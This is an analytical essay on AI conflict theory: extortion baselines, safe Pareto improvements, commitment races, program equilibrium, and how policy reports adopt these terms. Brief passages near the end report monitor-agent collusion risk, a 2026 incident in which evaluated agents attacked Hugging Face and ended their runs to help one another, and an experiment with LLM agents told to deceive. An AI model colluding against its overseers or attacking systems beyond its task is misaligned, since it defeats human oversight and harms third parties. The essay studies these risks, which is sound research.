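Theorems are needed to find out whether an SPI exists and whom it can help, because the answers are hard to guess from the informal definition, "better for everyone, whatever they were going to do." In a game of Chicken where a driver who dares alone gets 5 and his opponent gets 1, Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that no token game with payments between the drivers is an SPI. If the first driver's payoff for daring alone rises from 5 to 6, such an SPI becomes possible, but it can benefit only him.

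The definition also doesn't settle whether self-interested agents would agree to an SPI, which is the question a developer would most want answered. The best answer so far is a theorem with doubtful assumptions. But proving it required writing down those assumptions and the algorithm, which allowed Finnveden to find the unconditional offer.

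## The extortion baseline

A safe Pareto improvement doesn't change the parties' demands, so an agent still has to decide which demands to accept. A policy popular on LessWrong is to refuse extortion and accept fair trade. An agent that follows it gives nobody a reason to threaten it and can still trade. But an agent can't apply the policy without a way to tell extortion from trade, and the payoffs of accepting and refusing aren't enough to distinguish them.

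*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay from a website about s-risks, illustrates the difficulty. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that would wipe out everything Bob has and cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If Bob pays, he is $9,000 better off than if she presses the button, and she is $1,500 better off. Both gain, as a buyer and a seller can from a sale. Alice's proposal looks like extortion only because we compare it with a third outcome, in which she neither presses the button nor asks for money.

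That third outcome is the *baseline*. A proposal is a trade if the target ends up better off than the baseline by accepting and no worse off by refusing. It is extortion if the target ends up worse off than the baseline either way. Bob has $10,000 at the baseline, $9,000 if he pays and nothing if he refuses, so Alice is extorting him. This case is easy because nobody would choose a different baseline.

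### A plant and its neighbour

Suppose a plant harms its neighbour by 10, and the plant's owner asks her for 5 to close it. In one version, the plant earns him 2. In the other, it loses him 1, and he built it only to collect the payment. The owner's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Profitable plant | Loss-making plant |
|---|---|---|
| **Plant runs** | 2, −10 | −1, −10 |
| **Neighbour pays 5, plant closes** | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
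| **No plant, no payment** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The neighbour's payoffs are the same in both versions, but most people would call the first proposal a trade and the second extortion. Whether they are right depends on which of four baselines they use.

The **no-interaction** baseline is what the neighbour would have if the owner had never come into her life. She would have 0 in both versions, so both proposals count as extortion. This baseline is easy to apply, but a lot of ordinary bargaining also counts as extortion under it, since anyone who pays a noisy bar to close early would be better off if the bar had never existed.

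One baseline is what the owner would do if the neighbour could neither pay nor react. He would run the profitable plant, which leaves her with −10, so his proposal is a trade. He wouldn't run the loss-making one, so her baseline there is 0 and the proposal is extortion. This matches the common intuition, and AI researchers mostly use some version of it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the default might be "what you would have done if you were just maximizing your own utility". An odd consequence is that a callous person's demand can count as a trade when a kinder person's identical demand would be extortion. If a boatman demands $10,000 to rescue a drowning man, he is an extortionist if he would have rescued a penniless man for nothing, but a trader if he would have rowed on.

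One possible baseline is **the expected course of events**. If the plant has run for 20 years, everyone expects it to run tomorrow, so the baseline is −10 and the offer to close it is a trade. If it opened last week, the neighbour could reasonably expect clean air, so the same offer is extortion. The owner's profits matter only through their effect on expectations, since people don't expect a plant to keep running at a loss. An owner who can afford to lose 1 a year can therefore turn extortion into trade by running the plant until people expect it to continue.

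**What the target is morally owed.** If the neighbour has a right to clean air, her baseline is 0 and both proposals are extortion. If the owner has a right to pollute, both are trades. This baseline separates the two proposals only if the right to pollute covers people who run a business but not people who pollute in order to be paid to stop.

### Nozick's rule for hard cases

The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed the last two baselines in his 1969 essay *Coercion*. He compared a proposal with the normal or expected course of events, using "expected" to cover both what people predict and what morality requires. The two usually agree. A robber who says "your money or your life" departs from both, since people don't normally shoot passers-by and ought not to.

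Nozick also described cases in which the normal and moral baselines give different answers. In one, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed. In another, a dealer who normally sells an addict drugs for money says that today he will supply them only if the addict beats somebody up. This is a threat compared with what normally happens, because the addict would lose his usual supply, but an offer by the moral baseline, because the dealer should not be supplying drugs at all.

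Nozick thought both proposals were threats. He suggested that when the normal and the morally required courses differ, we should use whichever one the target prefers as the baseline. The slave prefers not to be beaten, and the addict prefers his usual purchase. If the neighbour has a right to clean air but the plant has run for 20 years, the two courses differ and she prefers the clean air. Under this rule, the owner is threatening her even if his plant is profitable.

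Nozick also anticipated the plant example. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) distinguishes between paying a neighbour not to put up a building he wants and paying him not to put up one he planned only in order to be paid to drop it. Nozick considered only the first a productive exchange. The distinction therefore predates work on AI conflict, but AI researchers needed a version exact enough to put into a machine.

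### Armstrong's definition

Stuart Armstrong, who has written a good deal about AI safety, set out one such version in *Extortion and trade negotiations*. An extorter can let the default happen or make a threat. If he makes the threat, the victim surrenders or resists, and if she resists, he decides whether to carry it out. The situation is extortion if it meets these conditions:

- The victim's surrender is the best outcome for the extorter.
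- Surrender is worse for the victim than the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than not carrying it out, and also worse than the default.
- The carried-out threat is worse for the victim than the default.

Armstrong needs the last condition because traders make threats too. Each side in a negotiation implicitly threatens to walk away, but walking away only leaves the other side where it started.

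The loss-making plant meets all four conditions only if the default is no plant. The owner's best outcome is the 5, the neighbour prefers 0 to −5, he loses 1 by running the plant, and she loses 10. If the default is a running plant, the definition no longer applies, because surrender would improve her position from −10 to −5. The profitable plant fails under either default, because the owner gains 2 by running it and so would lose nothing by carrying out the threat.

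Armstrong's definition also misses some threats. Suppose the owner would otherwise have run his plant at 70 per cent of capacity, for a harm of 7, and says he will run it at full capacity unless he gets his 5. He is threatening the neighbour with 3 units of harm that she would not otherwise have suffered, so this isn't an ordinary trade. But it isn't extortion on Armstrong's definition either, because paying leaves her better off than she would have been by default (−5 against −7).

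Armstrong knew that the default causes most of the trouble. In one of his examples, a photographer sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them. That is blackmail if he was following them, but perhaps a reasonable service if they wandered into a shot of something else and he suppresses it for a fee. Armstrong then asks about a photographer who spends his time where couples tend to meet, and about a trade in which only photographers who do this can make a living, though none intends harm. Negotiators also try to move the default. One may say that he personally has no quarrel with you but can't answer for his army once it arrives, which presents the attack as something that will happen anyway.

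*Factors of extortion scenarios* adds a case in which the no-response baseline seems to condemn the wrong party. Some countries punish people who fail to help in an emergency. A complete egoist would walk past by default, so under this baseline the state is extorting help from him. Few people object, because the average person gains from having such a law. The essay therefore suggests asking whether a whole practice benefits the average agent, compared with a world that lacks it. This test gives sensible answers about the plants. When neighbours can pay profitable plants to close, the world loses 2 and saves 10 each time, but paying loss-making plants to close leads people to build more of them. However, an AI system facing a single demand would have to work out which practice the demand belongs to, and the other party would describe it as part of whichever practice sounded most acceptable.

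One practical difference between extortion and hard bargaining, whatever anyone's morals, is the value of a reputation for carrying out threats. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* points out that a reputation for wrecking deals is not worth having, because potential partners respond with fewer and worse offers. This makes it fairly easy to stand up to a negotiator who threatens to wreck a deal. An extortionist's victims can't avoid him by declining to do business, so a reputation for carrying out threats may well benefit him.

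### Bargaining rules that don't reward threats

Another approach is to leave "extortion" undefined and look for a rule for dividing gains under which making threats brings no advantage. A writer who goes by Diffractor took this approach in a LessWrong series. One post, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, starts from an existing rule, the CoCo value (short for "cooperative-competitive"). Each side names what it will do if talks fail. The two then choose the outcome with the largest total value and equally split the gain over what they would get if talks failed, with one paying the other if necessary.

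Under this rule, each side does best by naming the fallback that maximises its own payoff minus the other's. The owner of the loss-making plant will say he will run it, because running it gives a difference of −1 − (−10) = 9, while closing it gives 0. If talks then fail, he gets −1 and the other side gets −10. Closing the plant adds 11 to the total, which the two sides split equally, so the owner ends up with 4.5 from a plant that nobody wants. Diffractor notes that, in general, someone who acquires a free option that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid can collect $500.

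Diffractor's first repair required each side's fallback to be its best response to the other's, with no attempt to win the negotiation by hurting the other side. This is the no-response baseline in another form. If talks fail, the owner of the loss-making plant closes it and gets nothing, while the owner of the profitable plant keeps running it. The parties therefore still split a gain of 8, and the owner of the profitable plant ends up with 6.

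In September 2022, Diffractor proposed a more elaborate rule, the ROSE value. When one party acts and the other can only pay, as in the plant example, the rule simplifies to paying the acting party just enough to cover what he gives up. The payment is 2 for the profitable plant and nothing for the other plant.

| Rule | Payment to close profitable plant | Payment to close loss-making plant |
|---|---|---|
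| CoCo value | 6 | 4.5 |
| Equal split from self-interested fallbacks | 6 | 0 |
| ROSE value | 2 | 0 |

The mathematics reveals a conflict here that would be hard to find by verbal argument alone. The CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies a certain list of attractive conditions, so anyone who dislikes its consequences has to give up one of those conditions. Diffractor singled out the condition that a player should never do worse by having more options. In the game of Chicken, any sensible opponent swerves for a car that was built without a steering wheel. If you install a wheel, the opponent starts demanding that you swerve sometimes, so the extra option has made you worse off. A designer who wanted an AI to resist threats and never lose by gaining an ability might not notice that the two aims can conflict.

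The results may not solve the problem. The ROSE value ignores weapons that harm the other side whatever it does, but a threatener can still earn something from harm that depends on the other side's choice, in proportion to what he gains rather than to how much damage he can do. One reader also objected that the self-interested fallback gives agents a reason to change their preferences before they bargain. The owner of the loss-making plant could sign a contract that pays him 3 for keeping it open. Running it would then earn him 2, so what had been extortion would count as trade.

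Another reader objected with the example of a baker who will throw away a loaf if he can't sell it. Under the ROSE value, the customer need only pay him a cent, although the ingredients cost a dollar. The baker can protect himself by agreeing on a price before he bakes, when he can still refuse and keep his dollar.

Timing matters in the same way for the plant. Suppose it loses 1 overall because it costs 3 to build and earns a profit of 2 when run. Before construction, an owner who couldn't hope for a payment would not build, so the baseline is 0. After construction he would run it, so the baseline is −10. If the parties apply the equal split after construction, he gets 6 for closing a plant that cost him 3, so building it as a threat was worthwhile. Under the ROSE value he gets only 2 and loses money. Defining the baseline as "what he would do if she could not respond" is therefore incomplete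 without a date.

### When both sides refuse

Now suppose both parties have a policy of refusing extortion. The owner's profitable plant has run for 20 years, and he takes its continued operation as the baseline, so he regards his price of 5 for closing it as a fair offer. The neighbour believes she has a right to clean air, so she regards the offer as extortion and refuses. She then threatens to block his road, which would cost her 1 and him 4, unless he closes the plant for nothing. By his baseline her threat is extortion, so he refuses too.

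| Outcome | Owner | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour pays 5, plant closes | 5 | −5 |
| Plant closes without payment | 0 | 0 |
| Plant runs, road stays open | 2 | −10 |
| Plant runs, road blocked | −2 | −11 |

Both follow the policy perfectly and end up in the last row, where each does worse than if it had accepted the other's demand. Nozick's rule doesn't resolve this, because it uses the baseline that the target prefers, and each is the target of the other's proposal. Both proposals may well be threats in his sense, but he was explaining what coercion is, not telling people when to refuse.

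Armstrong illustrates the same pattern with the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, and that the Soviet Union had recklessly violated it. The Soviet government thought the default was that countries may station missiles with their allies, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Armstrong concludes that settling on some default matters more than finding exactly the right one, since people can adjust once they know what it is. That is true for avoiding the last row, but the choice of baseline also decides who pays. The neighbour pays nothing if the baseline is clean air, but may pay anything between 2 and 10 if it is the running plant. The parties therefore have as much reason to fight over the baseline as over the money, so agreeing on a baseline is also a bargaining problem.

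Refusing only some of the time, in proportion to how unfair a demand is, makes the policy less brittle but still requires a view of what is fair. Suppose the owner of the profitable plant demands 5. If the neighbour thinks an equal split is fair, the fair price is 6 and she should accept. If she uses the ROSE value, the fair price is 2. The owner gets 2 even when she refuses, so any chance of being paid 5 gives him a reason to ask, and she has to refuse every time.

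She also needs to know which kind of plant it is, which she can't infer from her own payoffs. An owner who built his plant to collect the payment has an incentive to show her accounts with a profit of 2. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni argues that fair demands are less risky because they are in some sense symmetric. Symmetry is a good guide for two parties dividing 10 units, but it helps a polluter and a neighbour much less because their positions differ from the start.

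### A concept without a name

A web search found no page that uses the exact phrase "extortion baseline". The search could have missed a private document or a talk, but the phrase is clearly not in common use. Armstrong writes of the "default" or "default point", *Factors of extortion scenarios* uses "default option", and Diffractor writes of fallback strategies and a "disagreement point", the standard term in bargaining theory. These terms don't mean quite the same thing. A disagreement point is what happens if talks fail, which for Alice and Bob could be the destruction of Bob's money. A baseline is supposed to exclude that outcome.

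This is a problem for the defence of AI conflict theory, which depends on people adopting the field's concepts. Nobody can have adopted this concept by name, and "default" is too common a word for its use to count as evidence. Evidence of adoption would have to be an example of a person or organisation that used to condemn extortion in general terms and now specifies what it compares a proposal with.

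Some researchers in the field do specify the baseline. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, describe a threat as a harmful action that the other party would "otherwise not be interested in", which is the no-response baseline. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of a language model to test whether such models could be made to treat threats against a surrogate goal like ordinary threats. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours about him. The scenario includes what it would cost the company to spread the rumours, so the model doesn't have to guess whether the company would have spread them anyway.

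The models they tested, from 2023 and 2024, had a more basic problem than using the wrong baseline. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. In preliminary trials, even strong models often gave in to these threats as readily as to the real ones, so the researchers had to add instructions telling them not to. A model that pays to stop someone from baking pizzas is not comparing its own outcomes at all.

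The researchers also labelled 69 of the 101 scenarios as ones where carrying out the threat would be immoral. In the other 32, an agent that judged proposals by what it was morally owed might have seen no reason to resist.

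## Where researchers and policymakers use the terms

Readers can at least search for "credible commitment", "commitment race" and "safe Pareto improvement", but the first is weaker evidence for the defence than the other two. Schelling was writing about commitment in 1956, and Fearon used the commitment problem to explain war in 1995, so a policy paper on AI can use this vocabulary without having been influenced by AI conflict theory. For example, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of how language models behave in simulated nuclear crises, takes its categories directly from books that Schelling published in 1960 and 1966. "Commitment race" comes from Kokotajlo, and "safe Pareto improvement" from Oesterheld and Conitzer, so when someone outside the field uses either term, the field has probably had some influence.

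Even when a writer uses one of the terms, they may mean something different by it or use it in a passage that doesn't affect the document's recommendations. Writers may also describe the same idea but cite someone else for it.

### An arms race in commitments

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* came out in December 2020, a year after Kokotajlo's post. It discusses commitment at some length and points out that several one-sided promises can have the same effect as a contract. If each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma makes a binding promise to help anyone who has made the same promise, the result is the same as if both had signed an agreement. The paper asks AI researchers for better algorithms for choosing which action an agent should commit to, and for better predictions of how others will respond. It cites work from 2006 on the first problem, so at least that request did not depend on AI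 conflict theory.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report from Google DeepMind, comes much closer to describing a commitment race. In its chapter on cooperation, Edward Hughes, Geoff Keeling, Allan Dafoe and Iason Gabriel imagine Rita and Robert, who have each asked an AI assistant to find them a restaurant. She loves Japanese food and he prefers Italian. An assistant that can credibly commit gets its way, so Hughes and his colleagues expect the most successful assistants to be those that commit "the fastest and the hardest". They warn of an "arms race" in commitments between assistants from different companies, citing a 2014 paper by Letchford and colleagues rather than Kokotajlo.

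The two ideas overlap, but in this arms race companies mainly compete to build assistants whose commitments others will believe. Hughes and colleagues worry about what happens when the stronger assistant wins. Robert has fewer options and may come to trust Rita less, without either realising that the software is the cause. The harm would be more serious if they were elected representatives dividing public money between education and social care. In Kokotajlo's race, the main danger is that both sides commit, as would happen if each assistant paid a non-refundable deposit at a different restaurant before hearing from the other. Hughes and colleagues mention this kind of disaster when they explain Chicken, but they don't apply it to Rita and Robert.

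They also use "commitment" loosely. One of their examples is a firm that uses AI to bring products to market sooner, which is an ordinary first-mover advantage. Another is a media company that produces so much clickbait that people stop reading better journalism, but publishing clickbait doesn't bind the company to anything.

The chapter's main recommendations are to be sceptical of safety claims based on laboratory tests, to measure how assistants affect society, and to consider giving regulators the power to make a company withdraw an assistant. It also recommends "circuit breakers" that can stop a runaway process, like those that pause a falling stock market. This advice would be the same without the passage on commitment, about which the chapter says only that assessing the effects may take a lot more work.

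### A citation of Kokotajlo

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025, gives commitment a much larger role. Lewis Hammond and his 43 co-authors list "commitment and trust" among seven factors that can make interactions between AI systems go wrong. They define credible commitment much as Schelling did, and cite Fearon and Powell on the conflicts that can arise without it. They add that the ability to commit also helps criminals. Ransomware, for example, works better if the hacker can commit to restoring the victim's data after payment.

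Their discussion of commitment also uses the phrase "commitment race", in quotation marks, and cites Kokotajlo. This is a clear case of a report using a name from AI conflict theory. But they use it in only one sentence, to claim that incompatible commitments could lead to a race. Kokotajlo argued the reverse, that a race could lead to incompatible commitments. The sentence also omits his main addition to Schelling, that an agent may have a reason to commit while it still knows very little.

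One of the report's case studies also stretches the older concept of commitment. It begins with Perimeter, the Soviet system also known as "Dead Hand", which was supposed to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. That is a commitment in Schelling's sense, provided the Americans knew about it. The second example is an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it and decided to trust it. Nobody was using the system to influence the people in the plane, so the accident shows the danger of relying too much on a machine but has little to do with commitment.

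The concept of commitment does affect what Hammond and colleagues recommend. They want researchers to design AI systems that can renegotiate commitments when circumstances change, and to look for ways of building trust that are harder to misuse than commitment devices. One suggestion is to give AI agents unique identifiers, so that each can acquire a reputation. These proposals make sense because commitments can serve extortion as well as cooperation, but none of them depends on the paper's sentence about commitment races. Hammond and colleagues also want to keep humans in the loop, but they note that American legislators had already proposed this for nuclear decisions in 2023.

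The report is weaker evidence of adoption by outsiders than its long list of authors suggests. Clifton, who wrote CLR's research agenda, helped organise the report, Oesterheld was a major contributor, and Conitzer was an adviser. Clifton's agenda had covered the credibility of commitments, so he may well have helped make commitment one of the seven factors. If so, he influenced many researchers at once, including some at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though according to a note in the report, authors don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

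We also can't assume that these three research documents took up the subject independently. Dafoe is the first author of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and co-wrote the chapter about Rita and Robert. Hughes and Gabriel, who co-wrote that chapter with him, later contributed to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*.

### The missing word "safe"

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* could not have used the name "safe Pareto improvement", because Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced it the following year. Both of the later research reports cite Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper, but neither uses the name when describing the result.

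Hughes and colleagues write that people may reach "Pareto-improving outcomes" by delegating decisions to AI representatives. This is a much weaker claim than one about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), because it would cover even the coin toss in Chicken, which is not an SPI.

The version in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* is more accurate. It describes how instructing agents to pursue something other than their true objectives can lead to "robust, guaranteed Pareto-improvements", which is a fair summary of the Demand Game. Here "guaranteed" means roughly the same as "safe". But the sentence comes at the end of a paragraph on cooperative dispositions, where the practical suggestion is to train AI agents to be less vengeful and less inclined to see every interaction as a contest. A developer could follow that suggestion without knowing Oesterheld and Conitzer's work.

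The full name is much more common among the people who developed the idea. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper cites at least four earlier papers with some version of the name in their titles, and Oesterheld or researchers at CLR wrote at least three of them.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats extortion similarly, warning that AI systems may threaten to reveal private information or to hack other systems. These cases are easy because almost everybody would choose the same baseline. The paper doesn't explain how an AI system should tell a threat from an offer of trade when people dispute the baseline, and the sources it cites for coercion date from 1968 and 2007.

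### Rivalry between states

Credible commitment can be indispensable to an argument about governments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not "trample" them if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. The United States would face the same commitment problem as the rising state in Fearon's model.

The paper examines two kinds of remedy. The first is a costly signal, which conveys a government's intentions or changes its incentives because sending it requires a sacrifice. The second is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to trample anybody. The whole strategy depends on the concept of credible commitment.

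Its definition is still looser than Schelling's. It calls a commitment a "pledge" and counts it as credible if adversaries believe the government will keep it. By that definition, the United States could make a credible commitment simply by convincing its rivals that it has no wish to harm them. Schelling would have said that such a government is only reporting what it would do anyway. A foreclosure guarantee meets his stricter standard because it removes an option.

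*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises a more basic objection to using the concept for AI developers. If we ask how to make a company's pledges credible, we assume the company wants the benefits of a pledge without having to keep it, and we look for rewards and penalties that would make this difficult. But outsiders may be unable to demand pledges, and the pledged tasks may be too complex for anyone to check whether the company has done them. The paper suggests it may be more useful to assess a developer's trustworthiness apart from any explicit promise. This is good evidence that the concept affects which options people consider, but the paper's complaint is that it leads them to overlook some.

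*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania on the rivalry between the United States and China. In it, specialists in AI and international security discuss whether a fast race would be more or less stable than a slow one. (Sarah Kreps is not the Kreps who wrote about game theory in economics.) The summary and introduction use none of the names from AI conflict theory, but they do mention credible threats. The contributor Karl Mueller thinks punishment will deter attacks on AI projects only if the threat of it is credible. A government will find it hard to make the threat credible when an attack is small or the attacker can deny it.

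Fearon himself contributed a chapter, but the editors describe its subject as nuclear deterrence. He argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let one nuclear power safely disarm another. If he is right, AI may shift the balance of power less than people fear, which would make the commitment problem from his 1995 article less dangerous. Mueller and Miles Brundage both warn that a state might attack because it believes a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm it safely. This closely resembles the case of the declining state, although the introduction describes it in terms of perception and deterrence.

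*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. It draws on work by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman to explain why arms control so often fails. A state can't rely on a treaty unless it can check that its rival is complying, but inspections thorough enough to establish this may also reveal military secrets. Vaynman also applies her work on arms control to AI in the RAND collection. People who write about these rivalries can therefore get their theory from political scientists who write about AI, without going through CLR.

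In these papers, "race" mostly means a competition to build something first, so it would also be a mistake to count search results for the word. The editors of the RAND collection did not impose a single definition of "race", and they mention an article that describes five different races between the United States and China.

### Public priorities and a proposed halt

The four terms are almost entirely absent from documents that set priorities for governments and research funders. Casper and Mindermann (2026) coordinated *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It is meant to complement the International AI Safety Report, with more emphasis on what researchers should do next. Its executive summary and list of priorities by policy area contain none of the four terms.

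The contributors want researchers to test several agents together, monitor groups of agents for coordinated misuse, and make agents identifiable so that people can trace what they do. A companion report includes "multi-agent stability" among its ten principles for managing agents. But the summary mostly presents interactions between agents as a security and reliability issue. It does not cover what two safe systems with different goals might threaten to do to each other, which AI conflict theory would have added.

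One possible link is that Alan Chan and Adam Gleave contributed to both the Singapore document and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, and both documents recommend identifying individual agents. In *Multi-Agent Risks*, the earlier of the two, identifiers support reputations, which could make dangerous commitment devices less necessary. In the Singapore document, they help people trace an agent's actions. The proposal may have come from the earlier report, but the Singapore document does not include the argument about commitment. The earlier report also credits the idea of identifiers to Chan and colleagues, not to a theory of threats.

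*Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, summarises a September 2025 meeting on advanced AI at the United States Capitol, where two members of Congress joined about 80 people. Participants worried that rivalry with China could lead to "miscalculation and escalation". The federation's six policy options include war games about escalation driven by AI. Such a game could easily include two governments that have handed their threats over to software, but the executive summary doesn't suggest this. It also contains none of the four terms.

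*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented at a conference in 2026, uses none of the four terms in its main text. This is the most surprising absence, because the team works at MIRI, where people have argued about commitments between AI systems for years, and thanks Kokotajlo for his comments. The paper proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, track the specialised chips needed for such runs, and restrict some kinds of research. It refers to a lack of trust, a need for verification and a "collective action problem", for which it cites a 2016 model of competing AI developers by Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. That model is game theory, but it doesn't cover threats or bargaining between AI systems.

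Scher and colleagues still face the commitment problem. Verification can show that a country is obeying the agreement today, but not that it will do so next year. They acknowledge that if countries keep their chips, one of them could abandon the agreement and quickly try to build superintelligence. If they dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others time to react. Dismantling would therefore bind each country much as throwing away the steering wheel binds a driver. Scher and colleagues consider this option but choose to let countries keep their chips, to preserve the safe uses of existing AI, and they describe the choice clearly without using any game-theoretic terms.

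### Terms and documents

In the table, "absent" means that the named document, or the part of it given in brackets, does not contain the term or an obvious equivalent. A dash means only that no use has been established.

| Document | Credible commitment | Commitment race | Safe Pareto improvement | Extortion baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* | Discussed in detail | — | Older than the name | — |
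| *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (chapter on cooperation) | Used, sometimes loosely | "Arms race", citing Letchford and colleagues | Paper cited, "safe" left out | Coercion discussed, no baseline |
| *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* | Defined; affects recommendations | Named, citing Kokotajlo | Paper cited for the idea, without the name | Extortion discussed, no baseline |
| *Demonstrating Restraint* | Essential to the argument | — | — | — |
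| Kreps and colleagues (summary and introduction) | Credible threats only | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Casper and Mindermann (executive summary and policy priorities) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Federation of American Scientists (executive summary) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Scher and colleagues (main text) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The first column has the most entries, but the field can claim the least credit for it. The entries for the two newer names come from research reports whose authors include, or have worked with, the people who developed the ideas. Eight documents are a small sample, and a summary may leave out a term that appears later in the document. But policymakers are more likely to read the summary, so a term's absence from it still matters.

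### What citation counts could add

A search found no dated citation count from a reliable index for either Kokotajlo's post or Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper. Such counts would help gauge how much attention each has received, but they would be poor evidence of whether people had adopted the concepts.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* both cite Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper, and an accurate index would count one citation from each. The first report leaves out the word that makes the concept distinctive. The second also cites the paper for a separate point, that similar games should have similar solutions. A citation count would not show the omission or which of the two ideas a reader had taken from the paper.

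Citation counts can also miss influence. Kokotajlo published on a forum, and academic indexes often don't cover forum posts. His comments on the proposed halt would earn him no citation, though they may have led to a change that readers can't see. The chapter about Rita and Robert would also add nothing to his count, whether it drew on his post or reached a similar idea independently.

Self-citation would inflate citation counts in a field this small. When Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals in language models in 2026, they cited Baumann for the idea and Oesterheld and Conitzer for the more general concept. These citations are proper, but they raise the count without showing that anyone new has taken up the concept. Excluding papers by a concept's originators and their collaborators would make the count more informative, but someone would still have to read the remaining papers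 to see whether the concept had affected a recommendation.

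## Whether the theorems went unused

Critics and defenders of AI conflict theory agree that its theorems have changed no deployed AI system. But other theorists can build on a theorem, and experimenters may need one to design a test. Four results make a reasonable sample: Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium (2004), Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), and the theorems on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) that Oesterheld and Conitzer published in a journal in 2022 and DiGiovanni and colleagues in 2024. Program equilibrium is older than the field, so the field deserves little credit for its success.

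### From identical programs to simulation

Tennenholtz's paper includes the programs that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma when their texts are identical, but it also has a much more general result, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* calls a folk theorem. If programs can read each other, any feasible outcome of a single round can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure alone. A designer can conclude that cooperation is possible, but not that it will happen, because many worse outcomes can also be equilibria.

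The program Oesterheld proposed in 2019 cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it, and does the same. The 5 per cent chance keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. The chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average, and both players cooperate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where each player either takes 1 or gives the other player 3, a player who always takes the 1 against this program gets 1.15 on average, instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. The program responds only to the other program's behaviour, so an extra space in the other program's text makes no difference.

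Theorists still use both papers. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) cites both, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) starts from Tennenholtz's definition of equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues use Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs, to verify results about programs that cooperate only if they can prove that the other program will. They mention Oesterheld's simulations as an alternative but do not use them, because naive mutual simulation may never end.

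Duclaux and colleagues worry about too much cooperation, because an AI system that is supposed to monitor another may instead collude with it against the people who rely on them. In their model, each program therefore receives only partial information about its opponent, as a probability for each program it might be facing. If one program has a probability of 1, the opponent is fully transparent. If the probabilities are the same whatever the opponent submitted, they give no information, and the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. In their computer experiments, more information led to more cooperation, so they suggest controlling how much the agents in a monitoring scheme can find out about each other. This advice comes from a formal model that would not exist without the earlier theory, though they tested it only in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

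Duclaux and colleagues open their paper with the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. They find this puzzling under the classical theory, but they don't claim that the agents were playing a program game.

### Language models that read each other's programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, ran the most thorough of the recent experiments with readable programs. They first checked whether language models understand such programs. Each model read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with comments removed and the strategies'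 names disguised, and 84 per cent with every name in the code scrambled.

In the main experiment, agents based on the language model Kimi K2 played against each other. Each agent wrote a Python program that could read the opponent's code, and the two programs played ten rounds. Each agent then looked at the opponent's program and the results, and wrote a new program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated this ten times in each run and did ten runs. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, in which taking the other player's coins hurts that player.

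The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. The programs analysed their opponents' code mostly at the start of a run. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon settled on variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move and doesn't need to read any code. The agents still took their opponents' submissions into account when writing programs. A language model judge classified only 9.9 per cent of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous submissions.

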